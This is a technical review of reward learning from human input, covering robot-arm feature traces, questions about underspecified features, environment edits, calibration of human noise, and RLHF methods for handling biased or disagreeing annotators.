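A demonstration also combines all the person's wishes in one path. If she carries the cup low and around the laptop, the robot has to work out which features matter and how she trades them off. It learns only that the path as a whole is good, whereas a trace ranks all its states by a single feature.

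A trace contains no information about how the feature trades off against others, so the robot still needs a push or a demonstration to set the weights. The person giving the trace must also be able to isolate the feature and vary it deliberately.

### Six features on a real arm

To test the method, Bobu and colleagues had someone familiar with the algorithm teach six features to an arm with seven joints:

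| Feature | What it measures | How the expert traced it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height above the table | From high up down to the table |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 0.3 m | From over its centre outwards |
| Moved laptop | The same, with the laptop somewhere new in the test | The same, with the laptop in various places |
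| Person | Closeness to a person, in a zone that reaches three times as far in front as to the side | From in front of the person to the edge of the zone |
| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and, less strongly, to the line between them | Several kinds of trace, some with stated start or end values |

The raw state had 27 numbers giving the 3D positions of the seven joints and two objects. For the coffee feature, the network used the orientation of the robot's hand instead. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

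The learned features were much closer to the true features than an untrained network was (p < 0.0001), and they generally improved with more traces. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. The feature for two objects was the hardest to learn, and the network captured its general shape but not the finer detail.

The network did learn that detail when the researchers reduced the raw state to the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects. The larger raw state was a problem because many of its numbers change together. When a person moves the robot's hand away from a laptop, the elbow moves too, so a network trained on few traces may base the feature on the elbow. A full description of the arm and objects has 97 numbers, most of which follow from the seven joint angles. Even with 36 numbers, 27 for position and nine for orientation, the correlations made some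 learned features much worse.

The main results therefore depend on the researchers choosing whether the network used positions or orientations. They also tried automating the choice. They trained one network on each kind of input with half the traces, then kept whichever did better on the other half. This picked the right input about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. A robot in someone's kitchen would have to run that risk or ask the person which kind of input matters.

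### Comparison with deep IRL

The next experiments tested whether better features lead to better rewards. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature (laptop, table or person). It knew the cup's angle, which did not matter, and one other feature, which mattered as much as the missing one. FERL learned the missing feature from traces and the weights from pushes. The deep IRL network also had the known features, and learned from demonstrations that the researchers had designed to be informative. The demonstrations had 61 states on average, compared with 39 per trace according to the 2021 paper and 31 according to the 2022 paper.

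FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward than deep IRL's at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001), and they kept improving as the number of traces grew. Deep IRL's rewards did not improve with more data, and they varied more with the choice of demonstrations.

The researchers also used rewards learned from ten traces or ten demonstrations to plan paths between 100 random pairs of starts and goals. FERL's paths scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001), but its advantage was smaller than it was for reward error. The reported statistics imply that, after accounting for the other factors in the analysis, the choice of method explains about 36% of the remaining variation in reward error but only about 2% of that in path quality. A path passes through a small part of the space, so a reward can be wrong in many places without changing the route much.

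An independent comparison was less favourable to FERL. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested FERL against their own method, which needs no features and trains networks to score a person's input above slightly altered copies. Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks, using one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature.

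When the robot had every feature, FERL matched the feature-free method on one task and did better on the other two. When the robot lacked one or all of the features, the feature-free method had significantly lower regret on all three tasks, even though FERL received extra input.

One reason may be that corrections share an advantage of feature traces. A correction involves both a bad path and a better one, a contrast that demonstrations alone don't provide. Mehta and Losey also measured only the path for the task being taught, whereas FERL's clearest advantage over deep IRL was in reward accuracy far from the training data. Each of their tasks had at most two features, which leaves less to gain from learning features separately. Still, their result weakens the case for asking people for traces when they are willing to keep correcting the robot.

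### Twelve people and a simulated arm

Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 participants, aged 18 to 30 and all with a technical background, to find out whether other people could teach features. Because of the pandemic, participants dragged the arm with a cursor in a simulator. After an instruction video and a practice feature, each person gave ten traces for the table, laptop and person features.

The features that the 12 participants taught were far better than those of an untrained network (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964). With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference from the expert, and the researchers expected some loss of quality. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found them hard to produce with a mouse.

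The rewards learned from these features for the three tasks were more accurate than those from deep IRL (p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the physical arm. However, the pushes that set FERL's weights also came from an expert. The study shows that technically minded people can teach a feature, but not that they can carry out the whole process.

The researchers also told participants which feature to teach and explained exactly what it measured. A person at home who has just pushed a robot arm would have to work out for herself what bothered her. Bobu and colleagues think it is fair to assume that she knows, since she chose to intervene, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested this.

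### Learning a whole reward from scratch

The 2022 paper's main addition is a version for a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches the features one at a time and then gives a few demonstrations, from which the robot learns the weights. This version needs no β̂, because the person decides which features to teach before the robot starts work.

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep IRL on rewards with one, two and three features. FERL received up to ten traces per feature and one, two or three demonstrations, while deep IRL received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. With expert data, FERL's rewards were more accurate overall. Its paths were no better when the reward depended only on height above the table, which deep IRL could learn by itself. The difference in path quality was not significant across all three rewards, but it was significant without the single-feature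 reward.

The features that the 12 participants had taught gave no reliable advantage here. A single imperfect feature had still been useful alongside a correct known one, but a reward made entirely of imperfect features combines all their errors. The researchers note that deep IRL again benefited from expert data from the physical arm, and they expect people to do better with a real arm. But people who teach a robot from scratch will usually be novices, so the participants' result is the more relevant one until someone repeats the study with a real arm.

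### Unnecessary lessons and bad features

Neither paper measures how often the robot asks for a lesson when it has every feature it needs, or fails to ask when it lacks one. In the experiments with pushes, the researchers removed a feature in advance and reported only how well the robot learned after that.

The overlap in β̂ that the earlier calibration study found is a concern because a robot using FERL must respond to a push by either updating its weights or asking for traces. It can't make a partial update when the push is ambiguous. If β̂ falls below the threshold when no feature is missing, the person may have to give ten traces for a feature the robot already has. If β̂ stays above the threshold when a feature is missing, the person gets no chance to teach it, and the robot changes the wrong weight.

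The robot also keeps whatever feature it learns. Bobu and colleagues warn that a noisy or incorrect feature can make the reward worse, and they leave open how the robot should decide whether to accept it. One of their suggestions is to reuse the confidence estimate to check whether the enlarged feature set explains the person's input.

This check would be too easy to pass if the robot calculated β̂ from all its features together, because adding even a useless feature can raise β̂ but never lower it. Each new feature is another requirement that the smallest equivalent push must meet, so that push can't get smaller and the person's surplus effort can't grow. The robot would do better to test the new feature on later pushes and compare the rise in β̂ with the rise an irrelevant feature would produce.

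The other suggestion is to show the person the learned feature, or some behaviour based on it, and let her judge it. The user study offers some support for relying on her judgement. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001).

### Features that are hard to trace

Some features are too abstract for this kind of teaching. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which a person may care about without knowing how to move the robot's arm from more of it to less. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) say that people can't always break down what they care about into parts they can teach separately. They instead ask people which two of three movements are most alike.

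A language model can also propose missing features and write the code to measure them, as in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) extends this to typed corrections, but acknowledges that language models do poorly with personal or counterintuitive preferences. A person can trace such a preference even if nobody else shares it.

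Even a feature that is easy to trace can be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a cup beside a laptop and gave traces meant to teach only about the laptop. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup. None of the models they tested, including FERL, learned that only the laptop mattered, and all gave high values to the area where both objects had stood.

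Ngui and colleagues solve this by keeping the robot's motion fixed and having the person move the laptop instead. Since the cup and the arm's path stay the same, only the laptop can explain the change. From these traces, one of their models learned a feature close to the true one. That model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop away changes the model's input in the same way as moving the hand away. FERL still couldn't connect the feature with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether other people would find this way of teaching natural.

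In another test, FERL failed to teach the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. It learned the same feature for open and closed cups, because the robot's raw state doesn't record whether a cup is open. Extra traces can't fix this, since FERL can build new features only from what the robot already measures.

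## Asking the person about a doubtful feature

A robot that uses FERL asks for a lesson when its features can't explain a push. It has no reason to ask when it already measures a feature but has seen little evidence of how much that feature matters. Suppose a robot measures both the tilt of a cup and the cup's distance from a laptop. Someone who cares about both demonstrates the task five times, but she concentrates on keeping the cup level:

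| Demonstration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Distance from the laptop (cm) | 5 | 40 | 20 | 55 | 30 |

"Keep the cup level and ignore the laptop" explains all five paths well, so the robot gives that hypothesis a high β and may then carry coffee straight over the laptop. The robot's model includes the distance to the laptop, but this feature is underspecified, meaning that the demonstrations contain too little evidence about its weight. A low β can reveal an absent feature but not an underspecified one, because the robot already has a good explanation for everything it has seen.

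### A separate β for each feature

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu replace the single β with one for each feature:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)

Here βᵢ measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. If βᵢ is 0, the feature drops out of the formula, and every value of θᵢ makes the demonstrations equally probable. Someone who forgets the laptop because she is busy with the cup therefore gives the same demonstrations as someone who doesn't care about the laptop. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help the robot tell these two people apart, so it has to ask.

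The robot decides what to ask about by checking how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because a person who is controlling a feature tends to keep it steady. In the example, the variance is 0.3 for tilt and 363 for distance, but the units differ, so the robot can't compare these numbers directly. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators for every combination of features a person could attend to, and record how much each feature varies when the demonstrator controls it and when she ignores it.

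The robot then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is nine times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignore the laptop as among those who don't, and the observed variance in tilt is nine times as common among those who control the tilt. If the robot starts with even odds for each feature and treats the features as independent, it assigns an 81% probability to the laptop being the only underspecified feature, 9% to both, 9% to neither, and 1% to tilt alone.

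The number of combinations doubles with every feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. A feature that nobody cares about also varies a lot, and asking about it would waste the person's time. So a language model first removes the features a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. It is instructed to drop a feature when in doubt. This is sensible for the fork and marker the researchers put on the table as distractors, but it also means the robot never asks about an unusual personal preference.

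The variance test may also mistake an underspecified feature for a well-taught one. The researchers note that a feature can be underspecified because the scene hardly lets it vary, for example when an obstacle stands at the edge of the workspace. Such a feature varies little whether or not the person cares about it.

### Naming the feature

Once the robot has picked a feature, such as distance to the laptop, it tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It then gives the original demonstrations a low β for laptop distance and a high β for everything else, and gives the new demonstrations the reverse. Without these separate values, a person who lets the cup tilt while she concentrates on the laptop would seem to care less about tilt than she does.

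A simulated person completely ignored one of four features in ten demonstrations, then provided up to five more demonstrations. Asking about the feature the robot had identified improved the reward faster than asking about random features, whichever of the four was underspecified. Height above the table left the least room for improvement, because paths that did well on the other three features often happened to stay low.

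The user study had 12 participants and used a real robot arm. The researchers told participants to care about keeping the mug upright, near the table, away from the laptop, and away from people. For each of two tasks, participants gave three extra demonstrations after each of three kinds of request: one with no guidance, one in which the robot first showed how it would currently carry the mug, and one in which it named the underspecified feature.

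To score the result, the researchers took the 20 test paths that the learned reward ranked highest and averaged their true reward, as a share of the range across all test paths. The last column below comes from a survey on what participants had emphasised, with 24 answers per condition:

| Request | Change in score | Emphasised the underspecified feature |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 20 of 24 |
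| Showing the current behaviour | −0.016 | 15 of 24 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 | 23 of 24 |

Only the explanation improved the reward, and it did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). Watching the robot's current behaviour was a poor way to find out what was wrong with it. After nine of the 24 tasks in which participants did this, they said they had emphasised only features other than the doubtful one.

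However, the gain depended on the weighting. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, those that followed an explanation changed the score by −0.017, about the same as the others. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). So the study offers little evidence that people give better demonstrations after hearing an explanation. The explanation mainly helps the robot interpret the demonstrations, because it can then assume that the person was attending to the laptop. That assumption might have worked fairly well here even without an explanation, since the researchers kept reminding participants about all four goals, which nobody would do at home.

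Some participants also misunderstood the request. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some showed it a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but the standard deviation of the laptop feature rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

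The study doesn't test whether the robot can tell someone who forgot about the laptop from someone who doesn't care about it, because the instructions told every participant to care. Someone who doesn't care would still have to give demonstrations that focus on the laptop, and the robot might conclude from them that the laptop matters. The researchers propose asking first whether the feature matters at all, which seems better.

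### Letting the robot do the work

Asking for more demonstrations makes the person repeat a task she has already found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows her two paths, and she picks the one she prefers.

The robot asks about the pair of paths from which it expects to learn the most about the weights. Suppose two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, by 4 units, and the robot thinks the weight on this distance is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. With β at 1, the person picks the farther path 88% of the time in one case and 12% in the other. Her answer gives the robot an average of 0.47 bits of information, while 1 bit would be enough to determine which weight is correct.

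A robot that treats the five demonstrations as reliable evidence is nearly sure that the weight is 0. It expects her to be equally likely to choose either option, so it calculates that it would learn nothing from her answer and asks about something else. The robot therefore becomes less likely to ask about the laptop as it grows more confident in its mistaken belief that the laptop doesn't matter.

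Merker and colleagues fix this by editing the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. They summarise what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell curve over the weights, then treat three groups of features differently:

- For well-taught features, the robot keeps what it learned.
- For underspecified features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight near zero. A language model votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant, and a more lopsided vote holds the weight closer to zero.

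The usual rule for choosing questions now picks pairs that differ in the underspecified features, because the robot is uncertain about those features. In simulations with one or two underspecified features, a robot with the edited beliefs scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. It also did better than a robot that kept its old beliefs but deliberately chose questions about the underspecified features.

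The method depends on a correct diagnosis. If the robot wrongly decides that a well-taught feature is underspecified, it discards a good estimate and performs worse until the person's answers replace it. Merker and colleagues leave it to future work to have the robot revise its diagnosis as answers arrive.

The robot can also name the feature before each question and ask the person to focus on it. In simulation this helped at first, but when one feature was underspecified, the score fell as the questions continued. The robot limits the weight vector to a length of 1, so if the laptop's weight grows to 0.8, the other weights together can have a length of at most 0.6. Answers based only on the laptop contain no information about how to balance it against the tilt of the cup.

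Real people benefited more from the explanations than simulated people did. Twelve participants answered ten questions per task, with and without the edited beliefs and with and without an explanation. Both additions significantly improved the reward (p < 0.001) by about the same amount, and using them together improved it further. In simulation, adding explanations to the standard method lowered the final score. This is probably partly because the simulated person weighs every feature correctly even when nobody directs her attention, while real people may not do so as they watch two animated arms.

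Participants also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation (p = 0.002) and reported less workload, about 17 on a 100-point scale compared with 25 without one. They showed no statistically significant preference for the explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

The researchers compared these ratings with ratings from people in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after an explanation. Physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002), but overall workload did not differ significantly. The study was also easier than home use would be, because the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis and the flawed demonstrations came from a simulated person. No participant had to teach the robot and then answer questions about their own omissions.

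### Moving the object instead of the robot

Neither kind of question helps if the feature is absent, because the robot can only name or vary features on its list. FERL uses a feature trace for this case, but a trace changes many things at once. Suppose the robot's hand is 10 cm from a laptop and 15 cm from a cup in the same direction. If the person pulls the arm back by 20 cm, the distances become 30 and 35 cm, and the arm's height and posture may change too. If she keeps the arm still and moves the laptop 20 cm farther away, the hand is 30 cm from the laptop but still 15 cm from the cup.

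Ngui and colleagues call this an environment edit. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until she finds the motion acceptable. The researchers collect the edits in extended reality, where a virtual arm can hover over a virtual laptop without risk and the person can swap an empty cup for a full one.

In a simple test with only a laptop to avoid, just one model learned a consistent feature from both kinds of trace. It was the model that used edits to tell the laptop from the cup beside it in the previous section. FERL learned the feature from traces in which the arm moved, but from edits it learned only small patches of high values directly above the laptop. Two graph networks, which also represent how objects relate to one another, marked too wide an area as dangerous.

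The model that was best at singling out an object was no longer the best when the robot had to learn a condition, which was to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues gave the models ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. The feature should stay constant along the closed-cup traces, and the graph networks made almost no error there. This test also involved no edits, and the researchers entered by hand whether each cup was open.

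An edit shows which object matters, but not always why. Moving the laptop away from the robot's path also moves it away from the cup and perhaps towards the edge of the table, and the person may have wanted any of these changes. People can't use edits to teach features of the robot's own motion, such as its speed or the angle of the cup it carries, because that motion stays fixed. Ngui and colleagues therefore present edits as a complement to moving the arm. They haven't yet tested how people choose between the two.

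### Doing without a list of features

Mehta and Losey avoid the problem of a missing feature by not using a list of features. Their neural network computes a reward directly from the raw state, and it learns to score the person's motion above slightly deformed copies of that motion. It also learns to score a correction above the part of the robot's path that the correction replaced. If the person ranks two of the robot's paths, the network learns only that ranking.

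The person doesn't have to provide much input, because the robot makes the copies itself. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings were enough in a 15-person study to teach a real arm to carry a cup near a table, keep away from the user, or scoop and pour. The results were significantly better than those of two other methods that learn without features, but on two of the three tasks they were not significantly better than those of direct imitation.

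A network that learns without features is at a disadvantage when a good list of features exists. Mehta and Losey had 500 simulated people each give one demonstration and answer ten comparisons. A Bayesian learner that knew all three relevant features did better than the network with the same input, because it had only three weights to find. With one feature removed, the Bayesian learner got worse as it received more answers, because it attributed them to the two remaining features, and the network ended up ahead.

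*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) extracts more comparisons from each correction. It compares the original and corrected paths at 30 matching points, using 876 corrections by 120 people. It also uses the robot's behaviour before the person intervened, for example by assuming that it got steadily worse until then. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, and those from before it were good for predicting corrections.

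Without the list of features, the robot also loses its test for a poor fit. A flexible network can find some reward that explains almost any input, so the robot has no equivalent of a β that stays low under every hypothesis. Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. The robot can then show the person two paths that the networks rank differently and ask which is better. But if every demonstration avoids both the person and the laptop, all three networks may learn the same wrong explanation. The robot also can't tell the person which feature it is unsure about, because none of its numbers represents "distance to the laptop".

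The method also assumes that the person's demonstrations are better on average than the bent copies. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach the far side of the table, so all her demonstrations stop short, and the network would learn to stop short too. They suggest that comparisons could expose such a bias, since she can recognise a complete path even if she can't produce one.

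### What each method asks of the person

| Method | What she must know | What she does | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | How to show the named feature in a movement | Guides the arm through new demonstrations | An underspecified feature |
| Merker and colleagues | Which of two paths she prefers | Picks one, about ten times | An underspecified feature |
| Ngui and colleagues | Which object is the problem | Moves it while the robot repeats its motion | An absent feature that concerns objects |
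| Mehta and Losey | What good behaviour looks like | Demonstrates, corrects and ranks | Either kind, if the raw state contains the necessary information |

Comparisons require the least of the person, who needs neither physical skill nor any idea of what the robot measures, but they work best when the robot has already identified what is in doubt. Environment edits require more insight, because the person has to work out for herself that the laptop is the problem. The method also doesn't specify when the robot should request an edit. FERL's test for a low β̂ could trigger that request, while the variance test could prompt a question about a feature the robot already has. A robot with both tests would still need to choose which to rely on when they disagree, and none of these experiments required that choice.

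## Estimating how noisy people are when they compare options

A robot that asks people to pick the better of two paths needs an estimate of how often they pick the wrong one. Ghosal and colleagues use β to model this tendency, treating it as a trait with a separate value for each kind of feedback. They study demonstrations, comparisons and stops. In a stop, the person sees the robot's planned path and chooses where it should halt.

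### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

The task uses a 10 by 10 grid of tiles in four colours. Each colour earns a different reward, which the robot has to infer. For calibration, the researchers set the rewards and ask for five pieces of feedback of one kind, then repeat this with three other sets of rewards. Since they know the rewards, they only have to estimate β, and they choose the value that makes the feedback most probable. Suppose a person compares 20 pairs of paths, where one path in each pair earns 1 unit more reward than the other, and picks the better path 15 times. The odds of a correct choice are 3 to 1, so the best estimate of β is ln 3, or about 1.1.

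Ghosal and colleagues first tested this on simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model exactly. The robot received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward, then planned with its average estimate of that reward. It lost about as little reward with the fitted β as with the true one. With β set to 1, it did much worse when the simulated people were very noisy.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the person's true β is 0.1 and she compares two paths five times, one of which is 2 units better for her. She has a 13% chance of picking the worse path at least four times. If she picks it exactly four times, a robot that assumes β = 1 assigns a 99.8% probability to her preferring the worse path, while a robot with the correct β assigns only 65%. Now suppose her true β is 1 and she picks the better path all five times. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 assigns only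 a 73% probability to the right answer, when the correct β would make it almost certain, but it still picks the right path.

The researchers prove part of this. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by some gap, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × gap), so a robot that assumes a high β quickly loses confidence in the true reward. They also claim that if the person never errs, the true reward fits her choices as well as any other reward does, whatever β the robot assumes. This claim is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. A reward that separates the options more widely than the true one makes the correct choices more probable, so it fits them better.

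Their advice to guess low when β is uncertain still works in the simulations, at least for planning. The estimated rewards were less accurate when β was too low, but the robot's behaviour was barely worse.

Real people also make systematic errors that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. In further simulations, some simulated people were short-sighted and others judged a path mainly by its best moment. Fitting β helped the robot learn from both groups. When simulated people had both biases, a robot with β set to 1 lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour. It lost 11% with a fitted β and 5% when it knew the exact biases. Fitting didn't help with people who were too optimistic about where their moves would take them. The best β for them varied more from one reward to another, so a value from calibration didn't transfer well to the next task.

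### When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, while a comparison is a choice between two. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative only when people were fairly rational. At low values of β, a well-chosen comparison was more informative, even though β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

Suppose the robot wants to know which of four colours a person likes best. There are 100 possible paths. One path runs through each colour and is worth 2 units if that colour is her favourite, and every other path is worth nothing. In a comparison, the robot shows her two of the coloured paths. On average, it learns this much from one answer:

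| β | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 | 0.24 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 10 | 0.50 bits | 2.00 bits |

A noisy person who can choose any path will usually demonstrate one of the 96 that give no information about her colour preference. A comparison excludes those paths. But when she chooses almost perfectly, a single demonstration identifies her favourite colour, while a comparison may not include that colour.

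A robot that chooses its own questions therefore needs the right β both to choose them and to interpret the answers. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable and demonstrations very noisy, and using β = 1 for everything hurt the robot mainly because it chose the wrong questions. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable of the three kinds of feedback, and the robot overestimated β for all three. It asked mostly suitable questions but gave the answers too much weight.

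### Seven real people

In the user study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues made the demonstrations hard on purpose. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth.

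Using the fitted β instead of β = 1 improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and helped more when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. These results come from 35 trials, five per person, so there are fewer than 35 independent observations.

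Participants in this study knew exactly what each colour was worth, and the robot could represent those rewards, so a low β could only come from how participants gave feedback. People at home cannot be assigned a reward, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to fit β without assigning one.

### One β for each comparison

Developers of language models also use comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the chosen responses higher scores. Developers usually describe these choices with the Boltzmann model for two options, and β is normally one constant for every person and question.

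In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. Their example of a biased choice is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a bias of this kind. Then

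β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

where c is a cutoff and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, c was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D at 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and a choice with D at 0.6 gets 0.002, which practically removes it from training.

The experiments used no human annotators. The researchers took questions from two collections designed to provoke cognitive biases and paired a correct answer with a biased one. They then labelled the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they preferred the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. On the larger collection, with 29 types of bias, the results were:

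| Language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with a separate β for each comparison | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did no better, because changing β for every label rescales the gap between the answers' scores without changing which answer scores higher. If three labels out of four favour the biased answer, a reward model with β = 1 fits them best by scoring that answer 1.1 units higher. Halving β doubles the gap. But if the biased labels have a β of 0.002 and the correct label has a β of 0.998, the best fit scores the correct answer 5.6 units higher.

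The judge has to consider the annotator's answer as well as the question. In a test on the smaller collection, Horter and colleagues set β only by how likely the question was to provoke a bias. The language model then gave 9.4% correct answers, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the chosen answer. Someone who avoids the trap in a question like the Linda problem provides especially useful evidence, which is lost if every answer to that question gets a low β.

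The gain depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with β = 1. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. This is unsurprising because each pair had one correct answer and one biased answer, so spotting the biased one nearly identifies the correct one. A good judge could overcome bad labels in this experiment, but many everyday comparisons have no correct answer.

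The method also treats the data as the only source of error. If an annotator has a good reason for her choice that the judge doesn't recognise, β falls and the reward model learns nothing from it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have established that people reason badly.

Two related methods estimate how reliable the annotator is, not how reliable each choice is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a true preference and estimate how often each annotator reports it. They give less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree, though even an evenly split comparison keeps half the maximum weight. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under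 Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let β depend on facts about the annotator, such as age. To separate β from the reward, they have to fix part of the formula for β in advance. They also assume that everyone shares one reward, so if older annotators want shorter answers, the model can only represent this as a difference in how rational they are.

### Disagreement as a sign of hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from the possibility that the reward model lacks information. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the reward model doesn't know each user's income.

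Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average. But 80% of the choices favor leaving it out, so a standard reward model with β = 1 scores mentioning it about 1.4 units lower than leaving it out. The same choices could have come from people who all mildly dislike the information and sometimes choose it by mistake.

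Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting scores each response by its average probability of beating each alternative. The ranking therefore does not reflect how much each person stands to gain or lose. People also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do in Borda count elections.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

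P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, people choose the better response 92% of the time. If one standard deviation is 5, they do so only 65% of the time. A response whose comparisons come out less predictably than its mean would suggest therefore gets a large σ. To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

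r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²)

The value r² is the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. If the means have a variance of 9, r² is 0.90 when the average σ² is 1 and 0.53 when it is 8.

The main experiment used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model never saw which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a version that predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores:

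| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The hidden standard lowered r² in both versions. But the two versions gave very different values for the same data, so no single value of r² can be used as a warning threshold. The researchers could tell that 0.53 was low by comparing it with the values for the separate datasets.

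The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Many harmful answers are helpful in a narrow sense, so the distributional models gave them high means but also large spreads. When the researchers scored each response at the first percentile of its range, the rate fell to 13.4% with the list of scores and 20.3% with the mean and standard deviation. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2% and 66.4% respectively.

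Siththaranjan and colleagues count careless choices as a form of hidden context. A low r² therefore shows that something unobserved affects the choices, which may be a second standard or noise.

### What annotators disagree about

Much of the disagreement in real data seems to have reasons behind it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and attributed most of them to factors such as length, format, level of difficulty or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of the sampled cases. The researchers inferred these reasons without asking the annotators, but their findings make it hard to dismiss disagreement as carelessness.

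Standard reward models often strongly favoured one response even when people were divided. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on every annotator's answer, and these were better at recognising divided cases, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *MiCRo* (2025) changes the model further by assuming that people fall into several hidden groups, each with its own reward.

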